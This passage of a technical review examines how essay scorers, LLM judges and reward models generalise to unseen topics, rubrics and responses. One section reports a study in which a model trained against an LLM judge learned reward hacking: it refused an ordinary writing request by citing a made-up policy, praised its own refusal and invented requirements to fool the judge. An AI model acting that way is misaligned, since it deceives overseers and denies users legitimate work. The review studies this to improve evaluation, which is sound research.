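To test for this, the researchers reworded the test critiques and had the judge rate them again. The judge kept its advantage over the original model and its ratings hardly changed, so it had learned more than the exact wording of the training critiques. But a reworded critique usually keeps its length, its number of points and its use of examples. If strong critiques tend to develop one point in detail and weak ones list several vague points, a judge could still use that difference after rewording. The researchers acknowledge that superficial cues could survive rewording.

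Rewording also barely changed the original model's ratings, even though that model overrated weak critiques, so stability under rewording doesn't guarantee good judgement. Translation into Mandarin changes the surface of the text more, and the results were mixed. After three epochs, the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. The longer training run did much better in Mandarin, but again on only one split.

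A stronger test would separate the quality of a critique from the kind of writer who produced it. Researchers could rewrite the strong human critiques in the style of a language model and the weak model-written ones in the style of the researchers, keeping both at the same length. A judge that relied on style would then rank many weak critiques above strong ones. An easier check would calculate the ranking error only for pairs of critiques by the same kind of writer.

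### New critiques and new subjects

The researchers say they tested the judge on held-out critiques, but they don't say how they divided the data. If they split it by critique, the judge might have trained on one critique of a position and been tested on another. Having seen a top rating for a critique of an argument's second premise, for example, would make it easier to reject a critique of the first. A split by position seems more likely, because the ranking error needs at least two critiques of the same position. If the researchers had picked a fifth of the critiques at random for testing, they would have included both members of any given pair only about 4% of the time. They also held out whole positions in the twelve-epoch run, though only to monitor training.

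Even if the training and test data were split by position, the test subjects wouldn't be new to the judge. For example, it could be trained on a position about approval voting and tested on one about a different voting rule. Its training data would already show how the experts rate common objections in that debate. The experiment therefore tests whether expert ratings help a judge assess more arguments of the kinds in LMCA. It is unknown whether they would help with a branch of philosophy missing from the training data.

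LMCA has topic labels, such as "decision theory", so researchers could run a leave-one-topic-out test on it. The main obstacle is that a topic with only a few dozen positions would give a very uncertain result.

At least one test should also use ratings from someone other than Cooper. She rated nearly every critique in LMCA, so the judge probably learned mostly from her ratings and was tested against them too. It could have picked up her views on which comparisons are convincing or how much detail a critique needs, and the test would count that as accuracy. Comparing the trained judge with Oesterheld's ratings, on positions absent from its training data, would show how much of the improvement other experts would recognise. The researchers already have more than 200 of his ratings.

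They hope to use judges like this one as reward models to train language models to argue better about conceptual questions. They expect those models to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses (reward hacking), so a preference for the wrong cues would do more harm in training than in a test.

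## Rubrics, examples and reasoning supplied at scoring time

A scorer trained on one teacher's grades learns that teacher's standard, so it needs retraining to apply a different one. Developers can instead supply the standard with each text, as a marking guide or a few graded essays. They may also require the scorer to write out its reasoning before it gives a grade.

Supplying the guide can reduce the joint error $\lambda$ in Ben-David's bound. A classifier that reads both the guide and the essay can pass an essay under one guide and fail it under another, so $\lambda$ can drop to zero even when the guides conflict. But the guides are now part of the input, so differences between them add to the divergence. The guide helps the scorer only if it has learned to apply guides that were not in its training data.

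### Critical-thinking essays under unseen rubrics

Kumar and colleagues tested this with their 500 essays, which are graded under six rubrics, two each for information analysis, argument generation and logical reasoning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on two of these pairs and tested it on the third, then rotated the pairs. The model reads an essay and a rubric, writes a short justification and gives a grade from 0 to 4.

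To separate the effect of a new rubric from the effect of new essays, they set aside 100 essays for testing and varied what the training data included about them. In the hardest setting, the training data contained neither the test essays nor the test rubrics. In the easiest, the model also trained on the test essays with human grades under the other four rubrics, so only the rubric was new. A third setting replaced those human grades with grades from an earlier version of the model.

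They also tried adding the six rubric-independent traits, such as how clearly an essay links evidence to its claim. GPT-4.1 labelled these for every essay. The scorer either received the labels as input or learned to predict them along with the grade, with or without a written observation on each trait. The table gives macro F1 on the unseen rubrics:

| Use of traits | Test essays not in training | Test essays with the model's own grades | Test essays with human grades |
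|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.353 | 0.376 | 0.431 |
| Labels as input | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.433 |
| Labels and observations as input | 0.341 | 0.369 | 0.405 |
| Predicts labels | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.415 |
| Predicts labels and observations | 0.329 | 0.360 | 0.373 |

Predicting the trait labels helped most when the essays were new. Once the model had human grades for the test essays, the traits added almost nothing. The written observations lowered F1 in all six comparisons.

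Adding human grades on the test essays raised F1 by 0.078, but the model may not have learned to apply rubrics better. Essays that do well under one rubric tend to do well under others, so a model that remembers an essay's high grades for evidence could guess a high grade for its conclusions too. The extra grades also gave the model 100 more essays to learn from.

No setting combined new essays with familiar rubrics, so the study doesn't show how much a new rubric alone lowers accuracy. The researchers also split the data by essay, not by topic, so the test essays may share topics with the training essays.

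GPT-5, given only the essay and the rubric, reached an F1 of 0.450, and GPT-5-mini reached 0.410. Kumar and colleagues say their best model trails GPT-5 by only 1.9 points, but that model had trained on human grades for the test essays. Their best model trained without those grades scored 0.403, below both GPT models. A strong general model could therefore apply an unfamiliar rubric at least as well as a small model trained for the purpose.

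Llama without any training had an accuracy of 37.2%, close to the 39.9% of the trained model without traits, but its F1 was only 0.222. It gave most essays the same few grades, so much of what the model learned from training may have been to use the whole scale.

### Matching an answer to a description

A scorer with a fixed set of output labels can't easily handle rubrics with different numbers of levels. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *ALICE*, avoid this by treating the descriptions of the levels as candidates. Their data contain 16,572 answers by German students to 112 questions in science and mathematics. The scorer reads the answer with each description in turn and gives each pairing a number $z_j$ for how well they match. The probability of level $j$ is then

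$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

If three descriptions get the numbers 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, their probabilities are 14%, 63% and 23%, and the scorer picks the second level. A question with four levels has four such numbers.

The scorer has to compare the descriptions of the score levels because they often overlap. Suppose the middle level for a question about reactor cooling requires an answer to mention radioactive decay or the heat it produces, and the top level requires both. An answer that mentions both fits either level, so checking each description separately would not determine the grade.

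Sun and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier remained competitive at grading whether an answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Description matching worked more consistently for grading students' use of particular concepts and skills. General language models given only instructions usually did worse than trained scorers, unlike GPT-5 in Kumar and colleagues' essay study. This may be because the trained scorers learned from 10,781 answers, while the essay study had only a few hundred essays available.

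The researchers held 22 questions out of training, so this tests performance on new questions in familiar subjects. Only two of the 22 are in physics and three in biology, and the same concept can appear in both training and test questions.

### A reward model for any rubric

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reward models to accept any rubric. Each model takes a task, one or two responses and a rubric. It produces an explanation followed by a score from 1 to 5, a choice between the two responses, or a verdict of true or false.

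The researchers started from more than a million examples in 45 public datasets and chose a varied sample of 20,000, many of which had no rubric. For pairs and true-or-false questions, they used rubric templates with three different wordings. For single scores, GPT-4o mini wrote a rubric where the dataset had none. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then wrote an explanation and a verdict for every example, and the researchers kept the 13,772 whose verdict matched the existing label. They made a smaller training set of 3,949 by removing every example that a small model judged correctly five times out of five.

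Judging from the published shares, the first filter kept about nine in ten examples from the two main mathematics and code datasets but only about four in ten from UltraFeedback's chat requests. Matching a score from 1 to 5 is harder than matching a choice between two responses, which may explain part of the difference. The two mathematics and code datasets made up 30% of the sample before filtering, 41% after the first filter and 47% after the second. Nearly half the training examples for a reward model meant to work with any rubric therefore came from subjects with checkable answers.

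Anugraha and colleagues report that their models matched and often beat established reward models and proprietary language models on tests of reward modelling, factual knowledge, reasoning and summarisation. Summarisation was not a new task for the models, because their training data included rated summaries.

A model that ignored its rubric but had learned what people usually prefer could also do well on such tests, so good results don't establish that a model follows its rubric. A stricter test would keep the two responses fixed and change only the rubric, so that the right choice reverses. The RMGAP benchmark does this with the user's request in place of a rubric, and even the best reward model it tested was often wrong.

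### What a written criterion leaves open

People can apply the same written criterion differently from one topic to the next. In Baumartz and colleagues' data, raters on all four economics tasks judged whether the student's answer reached a clear conclusion. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.54 on a task about relocating a company, 0.42 on a wind park, 0.32 on pilots' pay and 0.04 on nudging people to save energy. The researchers attribute the last figure mainly to one rater. Still, if trained raters disagree this much about a yes-or-no question, giving a language model the same criterion doesn't guarantee that it will apply the intended standard.

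The study's main result, that a language model could replace a human rater on most criteria, is weak evidence of transfer. None of the models needed training on the tasks, but the researchers picked the best combination of model and instructions separately for each criterion, after comparing them all with the human ratings. Across all the combinations and criteria they tested, only 15% of replacements did not lower agreement.

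The best combinations also varied. On average, the top-ten lists for two criteria had about five combinations in common. Including a transcript of the raters' training meeting often helped in economics, and asking about one criterion at a time often helped in medicine. Models specialised in economics or medicine had no apparent advantage. A developer with a ninth task and no ratings would have to guess which combination to use. Researchers could measure how much worse a guess does than the best combination by choosing one on seven of the tasks and testing it on the eighth, at least for the criteria the tasks share.

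Adding one sentence to a judge's instructions can improve its accuracy. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on RewardBench 2. Their judge scores each of four responses from 1 to 10 and is correct only if the right response scores higher than the other three. With general instructions, GPT-5.4 was correct 71.7% of the time. Adding a sentence about what matters in the domain being judged, such as valid steps and an accurate final answer in mathematics, raised this to 74.7%. Accuracy rose by 12.0 points in mathematics and 3.3 in safety, and fell slightly on following precise instructions.

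The share of ties for first place fell from 20.4% to 17.4%. Ties count as errors, and the drop is as large as the gain in accuracy, so the extra sentence may have worked mostly by separating responses that the judge had scored the same.

### Rated examples as a scale

An instruction to grade from 1 to 6 doesn't specify whether a particular teacher gives a 6 to one essay in ten or one in a hundred. Graded essays supply some of that information. A language model given essays that earned 2, 4 and 6 can place a new essay between them. Its weights stay the same, since the examples are only part of its input.

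A few scored examples can make a large difference. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) tested Llama models on answers from a series of short, structured interviews. On one question, three examples with low, medium and high scores raised QWK from 0.215 to 0.363. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), adding one low-scoring and one high-scoring essay as examples raised the correlation between ChatGPT and a human rater from 0.36 to 0.65 on one task and from 0.28 to 0.50 on another. Grading every essay too harshly by the same amount doesn't affect correlation, so the examples must have done more than correct ChatGPT's average grade.

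The benefit depends on which examples the scorer gets. In the interview study, the models already tended to score too high. High-scoring examples alone reinforced this, while low-scoring examples alone didn't show what a top answer looked like. With four or more examples, the predicted score moved towards the score of the last one. In the essay study, Llama got a single example, and its correlation with the same rater fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on the first task but rose slightly on the second.

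Examples may also narrow what a scorer counts as good. If the only top-scoring example on nuclear power argues from the cost of electricity, a scorer could treat cost as part of the standard and mark down an equally good essay about radioactive waste. This risk is greatest with examples from the new topic, because a scorer can match their content to the new essays. Examples about school uniforms share less content with those essays, but a scorer may also learn less from them about what a 6 requires on nuclear power.

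None of these studies measured this kind of narrowing. Researchers could measure it by grading the same essays twice, once with a top-scoring example that argues from cost and once with an equally good one that argues from waste. If essays that argue from cost scored higher in the first round and essays that argue from waste scored higher in the second, the examples would be narrowing the standard.

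### Examples from the same category or another

Lail and Markham compared examples from the same category (such as safety or mathematics) with examples from a different one. Before judging four responses, their judge received one response to another request, along with its score. Accuracy was 72.4% with a good response from the same category, 72.4% with an example from a different category, and 71.7% without an example. Lail and Markham conclude that examples anchor the judge's scoring scale in general and give it little information about the category.

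The experiment is poorly suited to answering that question. Its categories are mostly kinds of task, so two requests in the factual category could be about entirely different subjects. The judge model had scored the example itself, so the example carried no information about human standards. The judge also only had to find the best of four responses to the same request. Scoring all four equally harshly would not change which came first, so better calibration could help only by changing the ranking or breaking ties.

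The gains were also small compared with the uncertainty, which was about ±2 points on the baseline. Accuracy was 73.8% with a poor response as the example, slightly higher than with a good one. Averaging eight scores per response raised accuracy to 81.5% without an example, and adding the poor example raised it only to 81.7%.

A better comparison would give one scorer three human-graded essays on nuclear power and give another scorer three essays on school uniforms that had received the same grades. Both would then score new essays on nuclear power that humans had also graded. Reporting signed bias and correlation separately would show whether same-topic examples reduce consistent over- or under-scoring, improve the ranking of essays, or both.

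### Reasoning before the verdict

A scorer that reasons in writing can check claims one at a time and use what its base model knows about a new topic. In *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024), telling the model to explain its score before giving it was one of the two best instructions among prompts without examples, with an average QWK of 0.553. But extended thinking made little difference to how well models ranked philosophical critiques.

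Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens when developers use reasoning LLM judges to train other models. They used gpt-oss-120b, a strong open-weight model, as the standard instead of human raters. They had it score responses to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges, some to give only the score and others to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well.

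The researchers used each small judge to train three other language models. For each instruction, the model being trained wrote eight responses, the small judge scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. The strong judge then scored the trained models' responses to new instructions.

The table shows how closely some of the small judges agreed with the strong one on ordinary responses (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100), and whether the strong judge also came to give the trained models high scores:

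| Small judge | Agreement with the strong judge | High scores from the strong judge after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, learned the strong judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, learned the strong judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8B, learned to reason only from rewards for correct scores | 86.0 | No |

Models trained by score-only judges soon earned nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from the strong judge eventually fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this reward hacking. Rubrics written by the strong judge for each instruction improved agreement but did not prevent it either. Agreement on ordinary responses did not reliably predict which judges would fail, since the judge with the highest agreement in the table also failed.

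Reasoning alone did not prevent exploitation. Judges that learned to reason without copying the strong judge were also exploitable, as were judges trained on shorter reasoning. Among the latter, the problem was worse for the judge that wrote about 43 tokens before its score than for the one that wrote about 200.

### How the trained models earned their scores

The strong judge's scores for the models trained by the successful reasoning judges rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly. The researchers read the responses of one of these models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it had learned to deceive the judge.

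One instruction was to write at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed. The model refused, claiming that a platform policy prohibited such writing. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a comment praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The model used this strategy consistently in more than 100 responses the researchers inspected. The strong judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulation, and further changes aimed at this trick failed to stop it.

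The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The Llama model won 89.6% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but it won only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard questions. Another Llama model, trained by a judge that compares pairs of responses, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard questions. This second model invented requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

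### Response shift produced by training

In this experiment, the instructions for training the judges and the other models came from the same collection, and the strong judge set the standard throughout, but the responses changed. The small judges had learned from responses that ordinary language models wrote, while the trained models produced whatever earned high scores. The judge's own scores create this response shift, which leads towards the responses that the judge overrates most.

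A test on ordinary responses can easily miss such errors. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a type of bad response that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary responses. The researchers' 738 test examples would have less than a 1% chance of including one. Training for 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 responses per step, would produce about 12 of them even if the model never changed. Because the judge would score them highly, training would make that type of response more common.

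Copying the strong judge's reasoning probably removed many of the errors that only the small judges made. The trained models then had to exploit errors that both judges shared, so the strong judge's scores could no longer reveal the problem. The results with GPT-4.1 suggest that a developer who checks one language-model judge with another faces the same risk.

A judge used as a training signal on a new topic needs a stricter test than one used to grade existing essays, because its accuracy on human-written arguments about nuclear power, for example, doesn't indicate how it will score arguments that a model has learned to write for it. The judge may also make more errors that the model can exploit on a new topic, because it wasn't trained on which claims in that subject are false. Liu and colleagues did not test this, since their instructions were of a familiar kind.

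Periodically rating the trained model's responses by hand would be a more independent check, though the time it takes depends on the subject. A refusal to write 350 words about habits is easy to spot, but an expert needs much longer to see that a polished argument about free will is empty.

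## Training methods that aim at topic-robust scoring

Developers can add a marking guide or a graded example to a scorer's input, and they can also train the scorer to depend less on the topics in its training data. Some of these training methods need ungraded texts on the new topic. A school has those once its pupils hand in their work, but a company that sells one scorer to many schools doesn't.

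### Five topics or fifty

A developer who can pay for 1,000 graded essays could buy 200 on each of five topics or 20 on each of 50. The better choice depends on how much a cue's usefulness for scoring varies between topics.

Take one cue, such as citing a statistic. Suppose it adds 0.5 grade points on average, but this value varies between topics with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.4. Suppose also that a single graded essay measures the cue's value on its own topic with a random error $\sigma$ of 2 points. If the developer spreads $N$ essays evenly over $T$ topics, her estimate of the average value has a variance of

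$$\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The typical error is 0.19 points with five topics and 0.08 with 50. Collecting ten times as many essays on the same five topics would reduce it only to 0.18.

However, the cue's value on an unseen topic also differs from the average, typically by 0.4, and no choice of training topics removes that difference. When it is included, the typical error is 0.44 with five training topics and 0.41 with 50, so adding topics should help only modestly.

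Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2022), in *Diversity Over Size*, tested this on argument detection, in which a model decides whether a sentence gives a reason for something, a reason against it, or no reason. One training set had 17,280 sentences on five topics, and the other had the same number on 120 topics, with 144 on each. The researchers fine-tuned ERNIE 2.0, a pretrained language model similar in size to BERT, on each set. They tested both versions on topics absent from either set, with these macro F1 scores:

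| Training topics | Tested on minimum wage and school uniforms | Tested on 20 other topics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.629 |
| 120 | 0.724 | 0.659 |

Training on more topics raised F1 by 0.026 and 0.029 without any text on the test topics, but the number of topics may not explain the whole gain. The five-topic set came from a collection that *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* built from Google's top results, while the sentences on 120 topics came from searching a stored copy of the web. Schiller and colleagues also tuned one model on a single extra topic and the other on ten.

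Varying the number of topics within the larger collection produced a gain of at most 0.011. That test couldn't go as low as five topics because each topic had 144 sentences, so even the smallest training set, 960 sentences, required at least seven. In two other collections the gains reached 0.016 and 0.019, though one of these collections had the same topics in its training and test data.

Spreading labels across more topics may also reduce the number needed. ERNIE 2.0 scored 0.629 on the 20 test topics after training on 1,920 sentences, 16 on each of 120 topics. A model trained on five topics needed nine times as many labels to match that score. Schiller and colleagues put the cost of labelling the 1,920 sentences at $290, but they also used 1,440 labelled sentences on ten more topics to choose among training runs.

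In argument detection, the same labelling rule applied to every topic, but ASAP essay prompts can differ in marking standard as well as topic. This may be why training on all of the prompts sometimes makes scoring worse. A developer who spreads her budget over 50 topics should therefore try to use the same marking guide and raters for all of them.

A developer can train a scorer on pairs of texts that share a topic and differ only in quality, so that recognising the topic doesn't help. Original and revised versions of claims on the debate site Kialo come close to this, although a scorer trained on them mostly learns about wording and sources.

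### Hiding the topic from the scorer

A neural scorer first turns an essay into a list of numbers, its features, and then turns those into a grade. Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to identify the topic from the features. The part of the scorer that produces the features trains on the combined loss

$$L = L_{\text{score}} - w\,L_{\text{topic}},$$

where $L_{\text{topic}}$ is the discriminator's classification loss and $w$ is a weight. The discriminator trains to make $L_{\text{topic}}$ small. The minus sign rewards the scorer for making it large, which means producing features that don't reveal the topic.

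The weight $w$ sets how much scoring accuracy the developer will give up to hide the topic. The combined loss is the scoring loss minus $w$ times the topic loss. Suppose features that reveal the topic give a scoring loss of 0.20 and a topic loss of 0.01, while features that hide it give a scoring loss of 0.30 and a topic loss of 0.69, the same as guessing between two equally common topics. With $w = 1$, the combined losses are 0.19 and −0.39, so training favours hiding the topic. With $w = 0.1$, they are 0.20 and 0.23, so it favours revealing the topic.

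Adversarial training fails when quality differs by topic. Suppose 80% of the essays on school uniforms deserve a pass, but only 20% of those on nuclear power do. If the features have the same distribution on both topics, the scorer must pass the same share $p$ of each. Its error rate is then at least $|0.8 - p|$ on uniforms and at least $|p - 0.2|$ on nuclear power, so the two rates total at least 0.6. In Ben-David's bound, adversarial training has reduced the divergence to zero but raised the joint error $\lambda$ to at least 0.6. Without grades for the nuclear power essays, the developer would have no direct way to detect this error.

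Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training in an essay scorer called ATOP. They kept BERT's weights fixed and placed 16 learned vectors in front of each essay. Eight are shared across all topics and trained adversarially. The other eight are specific to one topic and can keep information about it. Because the new topic has no graded essays, ATOP estimates each essay's level from its own predictions for similar essays and trains the topic's vectors on those estimates.

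ATOP was tested on each ASAP essay prompt in turn, after training on graded essays from the other prompts and ungraded essays from the tested one. It averaged a QWK of 0.594 over all traits, compared with 0.481 for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. Without the adversarial term, ATOP averaged 0.575, so that term accounts for only 0.019 of the difference. Some of the rest may come from ATOP's hand-made features. BERT is a weak baseline by current standards, so the gain could be smaller for a scorer built on a stronger model.

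Removing the adversarial term lowered QWK by 0.039 on essay prompt 1 and 0.054 on prompt 8, but raised it by 0.007 to 0.009 on prompts 2, 4 and 6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those three differ from the others because they were meant for older pupils.

Removing the term also slightly improved scoring of relevance, language and narrativity. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to those traits depending more on the topic, but that doesn't explain the improvement for language, which in these data means grammar and spelling. Raters scored all three traits only on the four topics that call for a response to a text, so there was less difference between topics to remove. The improvements were at most 0.008 and could easily be due to chance.

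### Separating topic from quality

Disentangling keeps the topic information but separates it from the information about quality within the features. *Improving Domain Generalization for Prompt-Aware Essay Scoring via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2023) does this for essays without using any text from the new essay prompt. Keeping the topic information should help a scorer judge whether an essay answers the question, which a scorer with no topic information can't do.

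But the training data may not be enough to distinguish quality from topic, as with the probe whose flawed training arguments were all about nuclear power and whose sound ones were all about uniforms. Separating the two requires both strong and weak essays on the same topics.

Neither approach removes shortcuts that work on every topic, such as essay length. The part-of-speech scorer from 2020 measures length relative to other essays on the same prompt. Length measured this way is little help in predicting the topic, so training with a discriminator would not penalise the scorer for using it.

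In *Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring*, Li and Ng (2024) matched the best published results on unseen ASAP essay prompts with a simple network. They gave it only computed features, such as counts of words and part-of-speech pairs, and discarded those that correlated weakly with grades in the training data. The features most closely related to grades, including the number of syllables and the number of different words, all tend to rise with essay length, which suggests that cues tied to length matter a great deal. A new method for learning features should therefore have to beat this simple scorer before anyone credits it with finding what essay prompts have in common.

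### Meta-learning for reward models

Meta-learning usually simulates a move to a new topic during training. The developer holds out one training topic, updates the scorer on the others, and measures its error on the held-out topic. The developer then adjusts the scorer's starting weights so that the same update would have produced a smaller error, and repeats the process with other topics held out.

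Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, used a two-level method to train reward models. Each round includes training a language model with the reward model, because that is how developers use reward models.

The inner step takes one domain, such as physics questions, and starts from a language model already fine-tuned on answers in that domain. It trains this model further on the same kind of answers but gives more weight to those that the reward model scores highly:

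$$L_{\text{inner}} = -e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\log P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a reward of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, and one with a reward of −0.5 gets 0.61. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights would be about 148 and 0.007, so the model would learn almost entirely from the first answer. In Jia's experiments, larger values of $\beta$ worked better.

The outer step takes a pair of answers from the same domain, of which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, and tests the language model that the inner step produced:

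$$L_{\text{outer}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big).$$

If the language model gives the preferred answer too little probability, the outer step changes the reward model so that the inner training would have made that answer more likely. This takes a lot of computation because the method has to work out how the change would have affected every inner update, and Jia tried 50 to 200 updates per round. The next round uses the same reward model on another domain.

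The inner and outer steps use the same domain, so a training round doesn't really imitate an unseen topic. The method trains one reward model to be useful in many domains, in the hope that it will also be useful in new ones.

Jia tested the method in 22 held-out domains. Four were kinds of Amazon review, each held out in turn, and 18 were subjects of questions on Reddit, held out three at a time. The method used example answers from the held-out domains but was not meant to use people's preferences there. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with ones that people had preferred. These are the average win rates over the 18 subjects:

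| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 55.1% |
| Ordinary reward model, with answers from the held-out subject | 60.3% |
| Two-level method | 66.9% |

The two-level method beat an ordinary reward model by 6.6 points and had the highest win rate in all 18 subjects. Its lead over the best alternative was 10 points in physics but only 0.3 in philosophy.

The results come from Flan-T5 XXL, an older model with 11 billion parameters, and they measure the trained language model instead of the reward model's own accuracy. They may also be too high, because Jia chose the reward model by its results on "evaluation sets", a term the paper also uses for preferences from the held-out domains. The choice may therefore have used labels that would not exist for a new topic. The paper's proof that training converges assumes a much simpler shape of loss than neural networks have,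 and it gives no bound on the error on a new domain.

### Averaging models

Instead of training one scorer on every topic, a developer can train a separate scorer on each and combine their weights. All the scorers must start from the same pretrained model. If $\theta_0$ is the list of its weights and $v_j$ is the change that training on topic $j$ made to them, the merged scorer has the weights

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_j c_j v_j.$$

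Plain averaging gives every topic the same coefficient $c_j$. In their work on merging essay scorers, Lee and colleagues also tuned the $c_j$ to the new essay prompt, using 64 of its essays without their grades. They searched for values that made the merged scorer confident about each essay and its distribution of grades roughly match that of human raters on the training prompts.

They tested this with two language models, first by holding out each ASAP essay prompt in turn and then by moving from ASAP to eight essay prompts in PERSUADE 2.0, another collection of American students' essays. The table gives average QWK:

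| Method | ASAP, Llama-3.1-8B | ASAP, Phi-4-mini | PERSUADE, Llama-3.1-8B | PERSUADE, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on essays | 0.301 | 0.267 | 0.194 | 0.342 |
| One scorer trained on all essay prompts | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.401 | 0.453 |
| Plain averaging | 0.542 | 0.503 | 0.378 | 0.502 |
| Tuned merging | 0.602 | 0.629 | 0.512 | 0.483 |

In three of the four comparisons, tuned merging did better than training one scorer on everything, and it tied in the fourth. Plain averaging, which needs no text from the new essay prompt, did worse in three of the four. Most of the gain therefore depends on having ungraded essays to tune on.

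Within ASAP, the best merged scorer (0.629) did worse than the small part-of-speech network from 2020 (0.658 in the same study). On PERSUADE, merging did much better than that network. A strong pretrained model may therefore matter more when the whole essay collection changes than when only the prompt changes.

Much of the improvement from tuning seems to come from changing how the merged scorer spreads its grades across the scale. When Lee and colleagues removed the requirement about the spread of grades, average QWK on ASAP fell from 0.629 to 0.542 with Phi-4-mini and from 0.602 to 0.552 with Llama. A scorer that gives nearly every essay the same grade gets a low QWK, so widening the spread can raise QWK a lot. But the requirement assumes that the new essays deserve roughly the same spread of grades as the old ones. If the new class is much weaker, tuning could make the grades too high,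 much as adversarial training would.

Developers can also average the scores of several models. If each of $k$ models has an error variance of $s^2$ and any two models' errors correlate at $\rho$, the average has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 reduces the error variance by only 24%, and adding more models can never reduce it by more than 30%. Models trained on the same topics are likely to make similar mistakes on new topics, so averaging may help least there, even though that is where the developer most needs it.

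### Examples that break a shortcut

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of training texts. Each edit changes either a suspected shortcut or the text's quality, but not both.

Suppose a reward model scores an essay as $r = aq + b\ell$, where $q$ is the number of supported reasons and $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words. If every extra reason in the training data comes with 100 extra words, the model fits equally well with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ or with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so we can't tell from the data whether the grades depend on reasons or length.

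The developer could teach the model to ignore length by padding an essay with 100 empty words and labeling the two versions as equally good. Only $b = 0$ fits that pair. She could instead teach it to value reasons by replacing one reason with empty text of the same length and labeling the new version as worse. That pair requires $a$ to be above zero, but $b$ could also be above zero because both versions are the same length.

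A correction for length should carry over to new topics, because padding adds no value on any topic. Edits that change an essay's quality are harder to make, since the editor has to know the subject. Replacing "nuclear power" with "wind power" in a sentence about radioactive waste changes the topic but also makes the sentence false, so the original grade may no longer apply. If a language model makes all the edits, the scorer could also learn to use that model's style as a new shortcut.

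Zeng and colleagues found that inserting wrong steps into correct solutions to make training examples did not significantly improve their step checker. Its training data already covered every test subject, so the experiment did not test whether the method helps on new ones. A better test would leave whole subjects out of training and compare the edited solutions with the same number of ordinary new examples. It would also need to measure accuracy, because ratings that stay the same after an edit can still be wrong.

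### Passing unfamiliar topics to a person

A developer could also have the scorer pass texts on unfamiliar topics to a human marker. A simple detector could flag these texts by measuring how far their features are from those of the training essays. The features should come from the original pretrained model, since adversarial training may have removed the differences the detector measures.

Detecting an unfamiliar topic is only useful if the scorer is less accurate on it. The scorer trained on two TOEFL essay prompts did about as well on themes far from those prompts as on close ones, so sending the distant essays to a person would have added work without reducing the error rate much. A scorer can also misjudge an essay on a familiar topic, such as a polished but empty essay on school uniforms written by a language model.

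Suppose a scorer would misgrade 200 of 1,000 essays, and it passes the 200 least familiar ones to a teacher. If familiarity is unrelated to accuracy, about 40 of those 200 will be essays it would have misgraded, and its error rate on the remaining 800 will still be about 20%. If it would have misgraded 100 of them, the rate on the rest falls to 12.5%. Testing whether referral lowers the error rate requires human grades for both groups, on topics that the developer used neither to train the scorer nor to choose the detector's threshold. None of the studies of training methods described here ran such a test. Lee and colleagues warn that if every scorer they merge fails on a new essay prompt, tuning can make the result worse, and a developer can't detect this from the 64 ungraded essays.
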